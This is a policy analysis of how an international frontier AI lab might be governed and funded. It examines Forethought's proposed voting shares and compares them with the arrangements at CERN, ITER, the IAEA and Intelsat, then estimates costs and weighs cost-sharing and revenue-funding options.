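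Forethought does not say how the allies would divide their 15%. If they divided it in proportion to the size of their economies, New Zealand would get only about 0.2 percentage points. That is too little to block a vote on its own, since the United States could win without any single ally that holds less than a third of a point. New Zealand would also have no seat on the board, because Forethought gives seats only to countries with more than 1% of the investment.

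The 100-point case is the least likely at the beginning, because nobody will have bought the 23% yet. If unsold shares do not vote, the total falls to 77 and the United States holds 52/77, or 67.5%, which is enough to pass the two-thirds test by itself.

| Who votes | Total points | US share | Points the US needs from others | Equal-share allies needed if nobody else joins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
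| Founders only | 67 | 77.6% | None | None |
| Founders and countries in good standing | 77 | 67.5% | None | None |
| Founders and later buyers | 90 | 57.8% | 8 | Five |
| Everyone | 100 | 52% | 14.67 | All eight |

The table separates countries in good standing from later buyers because it is unclear whether the reserved 10% carries votes. Countries in good standing would receive their equity as a reward, and few or none would have invested enough for a seat on the board. If the 10% carries votes, the United States can no longer reach two thirds alone once other countries buy more than one percentage point, but if it doesn't, they would have to buy more than 11.

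Sales to companies would not help the allies, because companies may hold equity but not vote. If technology firms bought all of the 23%, the project would be fully funded and the United States would still have at least 67.5% of the votes.

In these cases only the second condition restrains the United States. Two thirds of nine founders is six, so the United States would need the votes of five of its eight allies, however many shares the project had sold, and any four allies could block a decision. If the United States voted in favour, any one ally's vote would decide the result in 35 of the 128 ways the other seven could vote.

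The draft treaty text in the appendix to Forethought's proposal omits this condition and requires only two thirds of the vote share for major decisions. A United States with 67.5% could therefore release the model weights and amend the treaty without any ally's support. It could also exclude a country that wanted to invest, because exclusion is listed as a major decision. By excluding such countries, it could keep the 23% unsold or in the hands of companies, and so keep its two thirds indefinitely. The omission may be an oversight, but the treaty, not the summary that precedes it, would bind governments.

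One fix would be to borrow CERN's stricter threshold and require two thirds of all shares, sold or unsold, but this would be too strict at first. The founders would have only 67 points between them against a threshold of 66.67, so almost every founder would have a veto until the lab found more investors. In the lab's first years, a two-thirds test on shares would therefore either give the United States control or require near-unanimity, depending on whether unsold shares count.

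According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in Intelsat and was guaranteed at least 50.5%, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus 12.5 points from other members. The United States could therefore never make those decisions alone, whatever its share. On some matters, including the budget and launches, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together held 8.5 points, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them indefinitely. A joint lab could use the same formula, and it would work from the first day.

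### Which decisions need which majority

| Decision | CERN | ITER | IAEA | Forethought's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly budget | Two thirds of states voting (V.2(c)) | Weighted vote if consensus fails (6(9)) | Two thirds of board members voting (VI.E), then the General Conference | Simple majority, so the US alone |
| Director | Two thirds of all members (VI.1(a)) | Unanimity (6(8)) | Board appoints, General Conference approves (VII.A) | Simple majority, so the US alone |
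| New members | Unanimity (III.2(a)) | Unanimity (6(8)) | Board recommends, General Conference approves (IV.B) | Open to investors; two thirds can exclude one |
| Treaty changes | Acceptance by every member (X.2) | Unanimous recommendation to the members (6(8)) | Two thirds of the General Conference (V.C), then acceptance by two thirds of members | Two thirds |
| Release of results or models | Convention obliges CERN to publish (II.1) | Weighted vote on the rules for sharing information (6(9)) | No counterpart | Two thirds |

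Forethought's entries for the budget and the director are inferred, because its list of major decisions includes neither. The list covers the choice of company to build the models, the limits on what values the models may have, their deployment, the release of their weights and the enforcement of the treaty.

#### The budget

ITER requires unanimity for its total budget but not for the yearly budgets within it, which is a sensible starting point. A parliament is unlikely to promise money for a decade if other countries can raise the sum without its government's consent, and a single unhappy member should not be able to stop the lab from paying for electricity. But training costs are rising, so a total fixed for five years would soon be too small, and every increase would give each member another chance to demand something unrelated in return for its consent. Founders could reduce the number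 of these unanimous votes by agreeing in advance to a rising total, or to a weighted vote for increases up to a stated limit.

#### The director

Requiring unanimity to appoint a director invites bargaining over the post, as it did when Japan won the right to propose ITER's first director. But it need not produce deadlock. After ITER's director Bernard Bigot died in May 2022, the council agreed on a successor that September, even though Russia was at war in Ukraine and shared the council with Europe and the United States.

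Dismissal deserves a separate rule. If removing a director also needs every vote, one government can protect a director who favours it, whatever the other members have discovered. CERN avoids this by requiring the votes of two thirds of all members for both hiring and firing. A simple majority of weighted votes can instead let one government remove a director. Under Forethought's rules, a director would know that the United States could replace them for resisting it.

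#### Releasing models and weights

CERN's founders settled most questions about release in 1953 by promising to publish the laboratory's results. A frontier lab will probably have to decide case by case. If it finds a dangerous flaw in a model it offers as an online service, it can switch the service off, but it cannot take back published weights. That is a good reason to require more votes for publishing weights than for offering a service, though Forethought would require two thirds of the votes for both.

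A high threshold favours whatever happens when a vote fails, so founders have to choose that default. If the default is no release, a third of the votes could keep a useful medical model off the market, perhaps to protect a member's own company. If the default is release, the same minority could force the release of a model that most members thought unsafe. Withdrawing a model should need fewer votes than releasing it, because a high threshold for withdrawal would let a minority keep an unsafe model in use. The council also faces different choices over stopping or restarting a training run, where delay has its own disadvantages.

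How often a council meets limits how much it can decide. The ITER Council typically meets in June and November, according to ITER's *Governance week* (2026), and an AI company may release several models between two such meetings. A joint lab's council could vote on standards that a class of models must meet, then vote individually only on models that go beyond anything it has approved.

#### New members and the rules themselves

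The case for requiring unanimity to admit new members is stronger for a frontier lab than for CERN, where a new member gains a vote and access to a laboratory whose results are public anyway. A new member of a frontier lab may gain access to secrets, and its shares change every other member's power. But unanimity also lets one government hold up an applicant over a dispute of its own. Sweden applied to join NATO in May 2022 but could not enter until March 2024, because Turkey and Hungary withheld their consent for their own reasons.

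A joint lab also needs a way to settle which decisions count as major. At the IAEA, a simple majority decides whether further types of question should need two thirds (VI.E). That is harmless on a board with equal votes. If a joint lab with one majority shareholder adopted the same rule, the shareholder could classify a disputed deployment as routine and then approve it alone. It is safer to fix the list of major decisions in the treaty and, as ITER does, to require unanimity for any change to the voting system. Such protections also make bad rules hard to change. The IAEA's 1999 amendment has not entered into force, which shows that founders may be unable to correct their mistakes later.

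### Should the United States hold a majority?

Forethought defends the 52% as feasible. The United States dominates AI, and if it doesn't join an international project it will probably dominate anyway, through private companies or a national programme in which allies have no votes. The other eight would be better off with a share in decisions about release and the models' values. American control of routine matters would also make the project faster, which would help if rivals outside it are trying to catch up.

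The argument depends on how well the United States could do alone. It has a large lead in computing capacity, but it relies on the Netherlands for chipmaking machines and on South Korea for much of the memory that AI chips need. If those two countries bargained together, they could ask for more than a fraction of 15% of the votes.

The most obvious objection to giving one country a majority of the votes is that it fits poorly with Forethought's own aim of keeping superintelligence out of any single country's control. A government that sets the budget and picks the director has great influence over major decisions before they reach a vote. The director can decide which models are ready for approval and which risks to describe to the council. The allies could refuse to release a model, but they would have little say over what the lab had built or who inside the lab had been using it.

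The United States could also protect itself without a majority, because more than a third of the votes is enough to block anything that requires two thirds. At the International Monetary Fund, it holds about 16.5% of the votes, which gives it a veto over the most important decisions because they need 85%. The Fund's members agreed in 2010 to give emerging economies larger shares, but the change did not take effect until January 2016, largely because it needed the approval of the US Congress. The last dozen or so points of Forethought's 52% would give the United States the power to act when no ally agrees.

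American governments have accepted a smaller share of the votes in other international organisations. The United States has one vote in nine during ITER's construction and one vote in 35 on the IAEA's board. But neither organisation is a close precedent, because neither builds anything that the United States depends on. A president who believed that superintelligence was near would have to decide whether to let other governments direct the country's most powerful technology.

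Giving the United States 40% of the votes might be a reasonable compromise. It would keep its veto over major decisions but would need a little over 10 points from others for routine ones, so it could act with a few allies but not alone. The American share of Intelsat started above 60% in 1964 and fell in stages until the permanent agreements capped it at 40% in 1973. The United States gave up its majority only after the satellites were working and the original arrangement had served its purpose.

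Forethought plans a similar renegotiation, but it could come as late as five years after AGI arrives, or 2045 if that is sooner. The allies would then be bargaining for votes after the period when they had the most reason to want them. If they accept an American majority to get the lab started, they would do better to have that majority expire on a fixed early date, or before the first training run the founders expect to produce AGI.

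## Dividing the cost among member governments

A government that wants more votes will usually have to pay more, so founders are likely to bargain over the council and the budget together. They first need an estimate of the total cost, most of which is for computing equipment.

### What a frontier lab costs

Juijn and colleagues based their figure of €30–35 billion over three years on an itemised budget of €31.5 billion. In 2024, they expected a lab to need about 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 units, each holding two AI chips, to compete with the leading companies by 2026.

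| Item | Cost over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | €13 billion | 200,000 units at €65,000 each |
| Connections between chips | €5 billion | A markup on the price of the chips |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | €14 million per megawatt, for 470 megawatts |
| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Energy | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
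| Other operations | €1 billion | Maintenance and administration |

Equipment and buildings cost about €61,000 for each of the 400,000 chips. Prices from 2026 are a little lower. *Sovereign Compute*, from the newsletter aicentral, reports that Mistral raised $830 million of debt in February, backed by 13,800 Nvidia chips near Paris. That is about €53,000 a chip, though a loan need not match the full cost. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that the European Commission hopes to raise €30 billion for seven data centres, known as "gigafactories". Each should have at least 100,000 advanced chips, so the cost would be at most €43,000 a chip.

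The proposed number of chips is now more out of date than the price. Large American technology companies plan to spend more than $600 billion on data centres in 2026, according to The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* (2026). That is over twenty times what Juijn and colleagues propose spending on equipment and buildings over three years. Much of this spending is for cloud customers, but the leading American labs also train their models in these data centres.

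One training run would use a modest part of the lab's budget. Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, so each chip costs about €15,000 a year. Using 100,000 chips for three months would cost about €400 million, and using all 400,000 would cost €1.5 billion, excluding electricity and staff. The lab would also need chips for experiments, failed runs and the daily use of finished models.

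Members would have to keep paying after the first three years because chips quickly wear out or become obsolete. Replacing the chips and their connections every four years would cost €4.5 billion a year, and staff, energy and other operations would add €2.3 billion. The lab would therefore need nearly €7 billion a year to stay the same size while its rivals grew.

Juijn and colleagues' staff budget may be too low. They note that companies such as Google DeepMind offer top researchers millions of dollars in equity, and doubling average pay would add €4.5 billion over three years. Electricity prices matter less, although McNeil cites a Commission report that electricity can cost two or three times as much in the EU as in the United States and China. On Juijn and colleagues' assumptions, the lab would use about 12 terawatt-hours in three years. At their price that would cost roughly €0.9 billion,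 which is less than they budgeted, and even at triple the price, energy would be below a tenth of the total.

EFAI's first phase, at just over €1 billion and only partly in cash, is about a thirtieth of that budget.

### How existing organisations set each member's share

CERN sets each member's percentage of the budget according to national income. For the 2011 contribution scale, described in *Scale of contributions for 2011*, officials took each member's net national income for 2007 to 2009, which is roughly what a country's residents earn in a year after subtracting wear on equipment and taxes on products. They converted the figures into Swiss francs at the exchange rates of July to October 2010 and calculated a weighted average for each member. Each member's percentage was its share of the combined total. For Bulgaria and Romania, officials estimated income as 72.3% of gross domestic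 product.

The CERN convention also lets the council reduce a poorer member's payment, and it gives no figure for the cap on the largest payments. The council revised the method of calculation in December 2025. On the resulting 2026 scale, published by CERN, Germany pays the most, at 20.4% of CHF 1.23 billion, and Estonia pays the least, at 0.17%. Associate members together pay another CHF 43 million. India, an associate, pays CHF 18.9 million, more than Finland, a full member.

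A state that joins CERN late must also contribute to equipment that earlier members have already bought, which lowers the earlier members' bills. This makes sense for accelerators that run for decades. Under the same rule, a country that joined a frontier AI lab in its fifth year would pay for chips the lab had already scrapped, even though the real benefit of joining was access to models and methods. Founders could instead base the entry fee on recent research spending.

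The IAEA bases its members' contributions on the United Nations scale. The UN averages each country's national income over several years, reduces the figure for countries with heavy foreign debt or low income per person, and then limits each country's share to between 0.001% and 22%. The IAEA adjusts these percentages because its membership differs slightly from the UN's. It also charges poorer members less for nuclear inspections and makes richer members cover the difference, so the United States pays about a quarter of the regular budget.

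ITER's members negotiated fixed shares instead of using an income formula. They recorded the shares in technical documents that the European Commission listed alongside the treaty. Euratom pays 5/11 of the construction cost (45.45%), and the six other members pay 1/11 each (9.09%). Once the reactor is running, Euratom will pay 34% of the operating cost, the United States and Japan 13% each, and China, India, South Korea and Russia 10% each.

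### Dividing €10 billion a year

Juijn and colleagues' budget averages €10.5 billion a year, so €10 billion a year is a realistic amount to divide. Under ITER's construction shares, the host would pay €4.55 billion and each of the six other members €0.91 billion. ITER's host is the whole European Union, and France, where the reactor stands, pays a fifth of Euratom's share, or 1/11 of the total, the same as the United States or China. A joint lab could similarly divide the host's share between a regional group and the country that gets the data centres, since few mid-sized countries could pay €4.55 billion a year alone.

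Equal shares are simple to negotiate but don't reflect the size of each member's economy. South Korea pays as much towards ITER's construction as the United States does, although the American economy is more than fifteen times larger.

Under CERN's 2026 percentages, Germany would pay €2.04 billion, Britain €1.51 billion, France €1.30 billion, Italy €0.96 billion and Spain €0.70 billion, together 65% of the budget. Estonia would pay €17 million. The figures change sharply if fewer countries take part. Six of EFAI's seven founders belong to CERN (Luxembourg does not), and the table below divides the same €10 billion among them, first without a cap and then with a cap of 25% on any one member.

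| Member | All 25 CERN members pay | Six EFAI founders pay | Six pay, with a 25% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | €2.04 billion | €3.88 billion | €2.50 billion |
| France | €1.30 billion | €2.46 billion | €2.50 billion |
| Italy | €0.96 billion | €1.83 billion | €2.50 billion |
| Netherlands | €0.51 billion | €0.96 billion | €1.32 billion |
| Poland | €0.33 billion | €0.63 billion | €0.86 billion |
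| Finland | €0.12 billion | €0.23 billion | €0.32 billion |

The cap saves Germany €1.38 billion, which the other members must pay. Italy would pay as much as Germany, although Germany's percentage at CERN is more than twice Italy's, and the Netherlands' bill would rise by over a third. A cap that limits one country's influence in a large organisation can therefore be unfair in a small one. Six founders would do better to set the cap at around 40% or leave it out.

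Income scales also don't account for how much each member gains from the lab. The UN scale assesses the United States at 22% and China at about 20%, so the two would pay almost the same if both joined. Yet the United States has about five times China's computing capacity and would give up far more by merging its labs into a joint one.

### Paying in equipment and computing time

An in-kind contribution is a payment in equipment, computing time or services instead of cash. Most of ITER's parts arrive this way. According to Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's share, members sign contracts with their own industries and deliver the finished components. Members also pay some cash for design, assembly and operation, according to EU Monitor.

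Members need a common way to value the parts they supply. ITER's members gave each component a fixed value in a special unit of account, with one unit worth $1,000 at 1989 prices. A member that delivers a component is credited with its fixed value, whatever the member spent. Fixed values protect members' shares from changes in exchange rates and differences in wages, since fabrication costs, according to ITER, vary widely between countries. They also make the project's true cost hard to establish. In 2018 the US Department of Energy estimated construction at $65 billion, while ITER's managers stood by a figure of about $22 billion.

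Fixed values would work badly for chips, which lose value quickly. A member that delivered 10,000 promised chips a year late would receive full credit for them, even though they had already lost about a quarter of their useful life. Founders could instead give credit for the useful computation a member's machines deliver each year, measured on an agreed test. That would also stop members from earning credit with old equipment they no longer wanted.

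EFAI's member states intend to provide 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years, according to the Élysée. A GPU-hour is one AI chip working for one hour, so this is equivalent to about 11,400 chips running nonstop, or about 14,300 running 80% of the time.

At Mistral's price of €53,000 a chip, spread over four years, each chip-hour costs about €1.50 before electricity and staff. The states' contribution would therefore be worth about €150 million a year, or €750 million over five years, nearly as much as the private partners' €800 million. It would be worth much less if the hours came from older machines. In 2024 the EU's shared supercomputers had about 32,000 AI chips, most of them from earlier generations, according to Juijn and colleagues.

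A single gigafactory would have almost nine times as many chips as EFAI could run all year on its yearly allowance, and Juijn and colleagues' lab would have 35 times as many. The largest American clusters of 2026 have several hundred thousand chips. If EFAI used all its hours for one training run, it would need more than two years to do what 100,000 similar chips could do in three months.

Sharing computing time is still a convenient way for countries to cooperate without building a new site. Canada has joined Europe's shared supercomputer network, and its AI minister told BetaKit that a planned Canadian machine could become part of it. In June 2026 the European Commission awarded a single consortium up to 2.5% of the network's capacity for a year to train an open model in all 24 official EU languages, aicentral reports.

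### How ITER's parts arrived late

ITER's designers planned for in-kind contributions from the start. The cost estimate in ITER's *Plant Description Document* (2001) assumed that members would mainly supply specific systems and components. Members liked this approach because their own firms would learn to build fusion equipment, but it also duplicated some work. For example, six of the seven members made superconducting cable for the same set of magnets, which meant paying for several production lines.

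Dividing the work led to delays in building the steel chamber at the centre of the reactor. The chamber has nine sections that must fit together precisely. Europe originally agreed to make seven and South Korea two, but Korea took over two of Europe's in 2016. In 2022 engineers found that the edges of the first sections were too far from the specified shape for the planned welding, and that cooling pipes on the surrounding heat shields had cracked. In 2023 they removed a section they had installed 14 months earlier. Europe delivered its first section in late 2024.

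| Date of estimate | When the reactor would start | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | No fixed date | €5.9 billion in total, of which Europe would pay €2.7 billion |
| 2006 | 2016 | No new estimate |
| 2010 | 2019 | €7.2 billion for Europe alone, in 2008 prices |
| 2016–17 | 2025 | €10.3 billion for Europe from 2021 to 2035, including running costs |
| 2024 | 2034 | About €5 billion more for the whole project |

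The 2001 and 2017 costs come from Research Professional News (2017), and the 2010 cost from the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision amending Decision 2007/198/Euratom* (2013). The figures are in different years' prices and cover different periods, so inflation accounts for part of the increase, but the estimated cost of Europe's share of construction still more than doubled between 2001 and 2010.

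In-kind contributions helped delay the ITER fusion reactor. Members divided the parts among so many suppliers that each could delay everyone else, and the managers could not simply replace a late one. The design was also incomplete when members signed the agreement, nobody had built such a large fusion reactor before, and weak central management added to the delays until a reform in 2015.

A data centre is easier to assemble from separate contributions because servers are standard products, but mixing different kinds still causes problems. In a typical large training run, every chip must wait for the slowest, and software written for Nvidia's chips may need changes to run well on AMD's. It would be safer for members to pay cash for the main cluster and contribute computing time for separate experiments, where a slow or late machine delays only its own work.

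### Fair return

Governments find it easier to justify a contribution if some of the money comes back. Fair return is the rule or expectation that a member's firms receive contracts in proportion to what the member pays. The European Space Agency applies it most strictly. It calculates a coefficient for each country by dividing the country's share of the contracts, weighted for technological value, by its share of the contributions. A country that provides 10% of the money and wins 8% of the weighted contracts has a coefficient of 0.8. If the coefficient falls too low, the agency steers later work towards that country's firms.

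The European Space Agency's fair return rule helped small countries build space industries and gave their governments a reason to keep paying. It can also force the agency to choose suppliers by nationality instead of price or quality. About 600 companies in 13 countries contributed to the Ariane 6 rocket, which first flew in 2024, four years late. Fair return was only one reason for the delay, but Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended abandoning the rule.

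CERN has a looser version. It compares each country's share of contracts with its contributions and classes the country as "well balanced" or "poorly balanced". A firm from a poorly balanced country that bids within 20% of the lowest price can win by matching that price. For March 2026 to February 2027, CERN's *Member States’ Industrial Returns and Statuses* classes 18 of the 25 full members as poorly balanced for supplies, including Germany and Britain, the two largest contributors. The two host countries, France and Switzerland, are well balanced. Members can evidently accept unequal returns for a long time, at least when they value the science.

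A joint lab could not give members a fair return in contracts on most of its spending. CERN assigns goods to the country where manufacturers make them or carry out the last major transformation, and under that rule much of the money for advanced chips would go to Taiwan. Chips and their connections take 57% of the total in Juijn and colleagues' budget. Members could divide the 29% that goes to buildings, energy and other operations, but an even split would put a data centre in every country. Juijn and colleagues recommend no more than five campuses, since distance between chips slows training. Members would do better to seek their return in computing time, access to models and chances for their firms to build on the lab's work.

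### Who pays when costs rise

At ITER, a member that promises a component must deliver it even if the cost doubles. This rule gives each member a reason to control its own costs, but if a component is late, all the members pay the assembly team's wages from the common budget while it waits. A joint lab should therefore charge a late member for the delay as well as for the missing equipment, unless the lab caused the delay by changing its specifications.

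CERN's members share cash costs according to the scale, but its council can refuse to raise the budget. In 2001 the laboratory found that its new collider would cost about CHF 850 million more than planned. CERN cut other research, borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank and took longer to pay for the machine, without extra contributions from its members to cover the gap.

A frontier lab could limit its costs more easily than a reactor project, by buying fewer chips and training a smaller model. A half-finished data centre can still be used, unlike a half-finished reactor. But a lab that repeatedly cut its plans would fall behind the frontier, and its members would have paid for a model they could have bought for less elsewhere.

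Founders also need to decide whether each member owes a sum of money or a number of chips. If chip prices rise, a €1 billion contribution buys the lab fewer chips, whereas a member that owes 20,000 chips has to pay more. Poorer members would probably want a fixed sum, while members that make chips or already own data centres could accept a fixed quantity.

### Raising payments in step

Rival governments may hesitate to pay large sums into a lab that the other side could abandon. In 1960 the economist Thomas Schelling described a solution, using the example of two people who each promise to give a million dollars to charity if the other does. Neither wants to go first, but if they divide the gift into many small payments, each can test the other's good faith without risking much money. Two governments could start with €100 million each and increase the amount every six months, as long as both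 had paid the previous instalment. If one stopped, the other would lose at most one instalment.

Phasing in payments would work only if access to the lab's secrets grew at the same pace. Otherwise, a country could pay €100 million and leave with training methods worth far more. Payment is also weak evidence that a government is limiting its own AI development, because it could pay its share while running a larger national programme. A US contribution of €5 billion a year would be less than 1% of what American technology companies plan to spend on data centres in 2026.

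Contributing chips would be better evidence of a government's commitment to the joint lab than contributing cash, since a chip installed there cannot also train a national model. If the United States and China each moved a growing percentage of their advanced chips into shared data centres, each step would reduce what they could do separately. But they would need a reliable count of the chips each had kept, and neither would want to put most of its chips on the other's territory.

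## Paying for the lab from revenue instead of government budgets

Governments would not have to keep paying for a joint lab if its customers covered its costs. Intelsat, the satellite organisation, worked this way for decades. Its members put in capital, sold satellite capacity, and got their money back with a return.

### How Intelsat's money circulated

Each member country named a "signatory", usually its state telephone company, to invest in the satellites and use them. The United States chose Comsat, a private company that Congress had authorised in 1962. According to Forethought, Comsat raised $200 million by selling shares, half to telecommunications carriers and half to the public. The money for the American stake therefore came from investors rather than the federal budget.

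Intelsat's permanent rules, set out in the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization* (1971) and its operating agreement, made each signatory's share of the investment equal to its share of all use. Intelsat measured use by the fees each signatory owed over the previous six months and recalculated the shares every March. Signatories whose shares rose paid those whose shares fell, at a price based on what the satellites cost, minus depreciation and debts. Votes on the board were proportional to investment shares, up to a cap of 40%, except that most purely domestic traffic earned no votes.

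The *Statements of Committee III of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969) warned that the board would be less effective if changes in shares altered its membership too often. The final rules let new shares affect seats and votes only once a year.

Intelsat charged members and non-members the same rate for the same type of service. It spent the income in a fixed order: first on running costs, then on a working reserve, then on repaying the signatories' capital as the satellites wore out. After settling with any members that had left, it paid the remainder to signatories as a return. The board had to set the rate of return as close as possible to the cost of borrowing on world markets, with an allowance for risk, but the treaty gave no percentage. If fees did not cover running costs, the board could draw on the reserve, borrow, or ask the signatories for more capital.

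Intelsat matched each member's ownership share to its share of use, which removed much of the dispute over fees. Joseph Pelton, an Intelsat official, put running costs at 30% of revenue in his mid-1980s account, *INTELSAT*. Suppose fees bring in $100 million, of which $30 million covers running costs and $70 million goes back to the owners. A member with 10% of the use and 10% of the shares pays $10 million and receives $7 million, for a net cost of $3 million. If Intelsat doubles its fees while use and running costs stay the same, the member pays $20 million and receives $17 million, so its net cost doesn't change. But if a member has 10% of the use and only 5% of the shares, its net cost rises from $6.5 million to $11.5 million.

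A joint lab could use the same rule, which would spare members an argument over what to charge for the models. It would also give the most votes to the country whose companies buy the most AI, which would probably be the United States if it joined. Founders who wanted a different balance would need either a cap like Intelsat's or votes that don't depend on shares.

Signatories also made money from resale. GAO's *Competitive Impact of Restructuring the International Satellite Organizations* (1996), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, cites an analysis that found signatories generally added large markups when they sold Intelsat's services at home. Many of them were national monopolies that also controlled which competitors could enter the market. If a member of a joint lab resold its models through a favoured national company, customers could pay much more than the lab charged,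 and the member would have a reason to keep other AI suppliers out.

### How competition changed Intelsat

The American share of Intelsat, held by Comsat, fell from 60.1% in 1964 to 19% by 1996 as other countries used the satellites more, though Comsat was still the largest owner. Shares were recalculated every year, so Comsat's could also rise. Aviation Week's *Comsat boosts its share of Intelsat to 20%* describes a year when it grew by about 2% because of usage and investment. Comsat held 21.8% when Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

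By then the business had become much harder. Intelsat's revenue was $519 million in 1987, according to *The Future of INTELSAT in a Competitive Environment* (Johnson, 1988), a study for the US State Department. About 82% came from full-time voice and data circuits, and the American telephone company AT&T was involved in about 32%, directly or through its foreign partners. Growth in those circuits had slowed from around 25% a year in 1980 to 7% in 1987, and new fibre-optic cables were about to cross the Atlantic and Pacific.

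Johnson found a "striking tendency to overestimate traffic growth" in the estimates that Intelsat's members submitted each year. Intelsat's director expected use in 1993 to be only 74% of what the members predicted. A joint lab that bought chips based on its members' forecasts could make the same mistake, and would have less time to correct it because chips become obsolete within a few years.

The uniform-price rule also handicapped Intelsat. Cables competed mainly on the busy routes between rich countries, and Intelsat had little freedom to cut prices there without cutting them everywhere. Johnson recommended prices that varied by route. A joint lab that charged every customer the same price would have a similar weakness if rivals undercut it on its most profitable work, such as coding, and left it with services that barely covered their costs.

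GAO's *Intelsat Privatization and the Implementation of the ORBIT Act* (2004) gives two reasons for privatizing Intelsat. Private satellite companies objected that it paid little tax and that nobody could sue it, and its own managers complained that decisions among governments took too long. All 144 member governments approved the privatization plan in November 2000, SpaceNews reported, and on 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites and nearly all its finances to a company registered in Bermuda. Signatories received shares in proportion to their investment.

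American law required the company to sell shares to the public by October 2001. Congress and the telecommunications regulator postponed the deadline repeatedly, and in August 2004 the board agreed to sell the whole company to four private investment firms. The company later took on heavy debts and entered bankruptcy protection in 2020. Its competitor SES bought it in 2025.

Governments left a small treaty body, ITSO, to make sure that Intelsat kept serving poor and remote countries. In ITSO's *DG Contribution to ToRs 1 3 and 5* (2025), its director-general complains that Intelsat ignored the agreed formula for funding ITSO and paid an arbitrary, much lower amount. ITSO's *Report of the DG on the Amended Article XIIcii* (2026) adds that member states have lost several orbital positions that they had held in common. ITSO is a party to both disputes, but its difficulty is easy to understand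 because it relied on funding from the company it was supposed to watch. If founders expect to privatise a joint lab, they should arrange separate funding, before the sale, for the body that enforces its public duties.

### Whether sales could carry a frontier lab

The lab that Juijn and colleagues costed would need about €6.8 billion a year to stay the same size. An Intelsat-style lab would also pay its members a return. With the chips half worn out on average, about €15 billion of the members' capital would be tied up at any time. A return of 8% would add €1.2 billion a year, so the lab would have to sell about €8 billion of services a year to cover both.

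OpenAI took in about $4.3 billion in the first half of 2025, more than two years after it launched ChatGPT, and spent $6.7 billion on research and development alone, according to press reports of its disclosures to shareholders. Neither figure comes from published, audited accounts. Sales did not cover the cost of frontier research even at the company with the best-known product, and investors paid the difference.

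The market has grown a great deal since. According to press reports, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic now each have annualised revenue in the tens of billions of dollars. An annualised figure is usually a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve, so it is unaudited and exceeds a growing company's revenue over the past year. It also does not measure profit. Still, €8 billion is now a fraction of either company's sales, so the market is large enough to support another lab of this size.

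Those sales would be hard to win. If the lab stayed a generation or two behind, competitors, including developers that give their weights away, would already be driving down the price of models like its own. The lab would also need to use some of its chips to serve customers, leaving fewer for training. And €8 billion only keeps the lab at a fixed size, while the leading companies reinvest their income and raise more money.

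Revenue therefore looks more plausible for paying running costs once the lab has a good model than for funding the first one. Intelsat started from an easier position because Comsat had ordered the first satellite before the other countries signed, and the signatories were telephone companies with customers waiting. A joint lab that hired an existing AI company would start in a similar position, with a product and buyers, while a new lab would have neither.

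### Equity, loans and guaranteed purchases

Founders could sell part of the lab to companies. Shareholders bear the loss if the lab fails and cannot demand their money back on a given date, which suits a risky project. But they will want either a say in how the lab is run or a high return instead. Forethought would let companies hold equity without votes, but investors can still exert pressure, because a lab that needs more funding has to keep them interested. OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a profit-making arm in 2019 because donations could not pay for enough computing power. It reorganised that arm into a more conventional company in 2025, again because it needed capital, with Microsoft holding about 27%.

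State loans keep ownership with the member countries. Governments can make repayment depend on sales, as European governments did for Airbus by taking a levy on each aircraft. If the product fails, the governments lose their money. Such a loan is easier on a lab than a bank loan, which requires interest payments whether or not the lab has released anything. But it also creates a conflict of interest, because governments would be regulating a lab whose sales repay them.

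Guaranteed purchases would give the lab customers before it had a product. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation promised $1.5 billion towards buying vaccines against pneumococcal disease for poor countries, if manufacturers could supply suitable ones. Members of a joint lab could promise to buy €4 billion a year of computing and model use from the lab for their hospitals, schools and ministries, and the lab could borrow against that promise.

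The conditions on government purchases matter more than the amount. If governments pay only for a model that meets an agreed standard, they avoid paying for a poor one, but the lab gets nothing until it delivers. If they pay regardless, the purchase is effectively a budget contribution. Governments could compromise by paying for whatever safe model the lab offers, at a lower price if it falls too far behind other suppliers' models.

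### What a six-month delay costs

Suppose the lab is funded by revenue and plans to release a new model on 1 January, but its safety staff ask for six more months of testing. Without the delay, it would earn €4 billion in each half of the year. With the delay, it keeps selling the previous model, but some customers leave and it earns €2.5 billion in the first half. If they all come back, it earns €4 billion in the second.

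| Funding | Income for the year | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Government budgets | €6.8 billion, as planned | Members wait six months for the model |
| Sales, with capital from members | €6.5 billion instead of €8 billion | Members lose their whole €1.2 billion return and €0.3 billion of repaid capital |
| Sales, with capital from banks | €6.5 billion instead of €8 billion | The lab must find €1.5 billion to pay its lenders |
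| Sales, half of them guaranteed | €7.25 billion instead of €8 billion | Members' return falls from €1.2 billion to €0.45 billion |

The last row assumes that members supply the capital and that governments pay for the older model during the delay. A government guarantee that covered only the new model would add to the pressure to release it.

On these assumptions, each month of delay for extra testing costs the revenue-funded lab €250 million. Under Intelsat's order of payments, the lab could still pay its staff and electricity bills, because the owners are paid last. With bank loans, the delay threatens the lab's survival, and its director would find it hard to approve the extra testing. A new lab with no earlier model on sale would be worse off under either arrangement, because it would earn nothing until July.

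A lab funded from government budgets loses no income in a year when it releases nothing, which is the best argument for paying from taxes. It may lose funding later if a parliament asks why it should support a lab with no releases. National budgets can also change for reasons unrelated to the lab. In late 2007 the US Congress cut that year's payment to ITER from the $160 million requested to less than $11 million. A lab with steady sales would be less exposed to such decisions.

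Public money does not guarantee caution either. NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite engineers' warnings about the cold, and a presidential commission found that pressure to keep to a crowded flight schedule had contributed to the disaster. NASA had promised Congress a shuttle that flew often and carried paying customers, so the case is also partly evidence against commercial funding.

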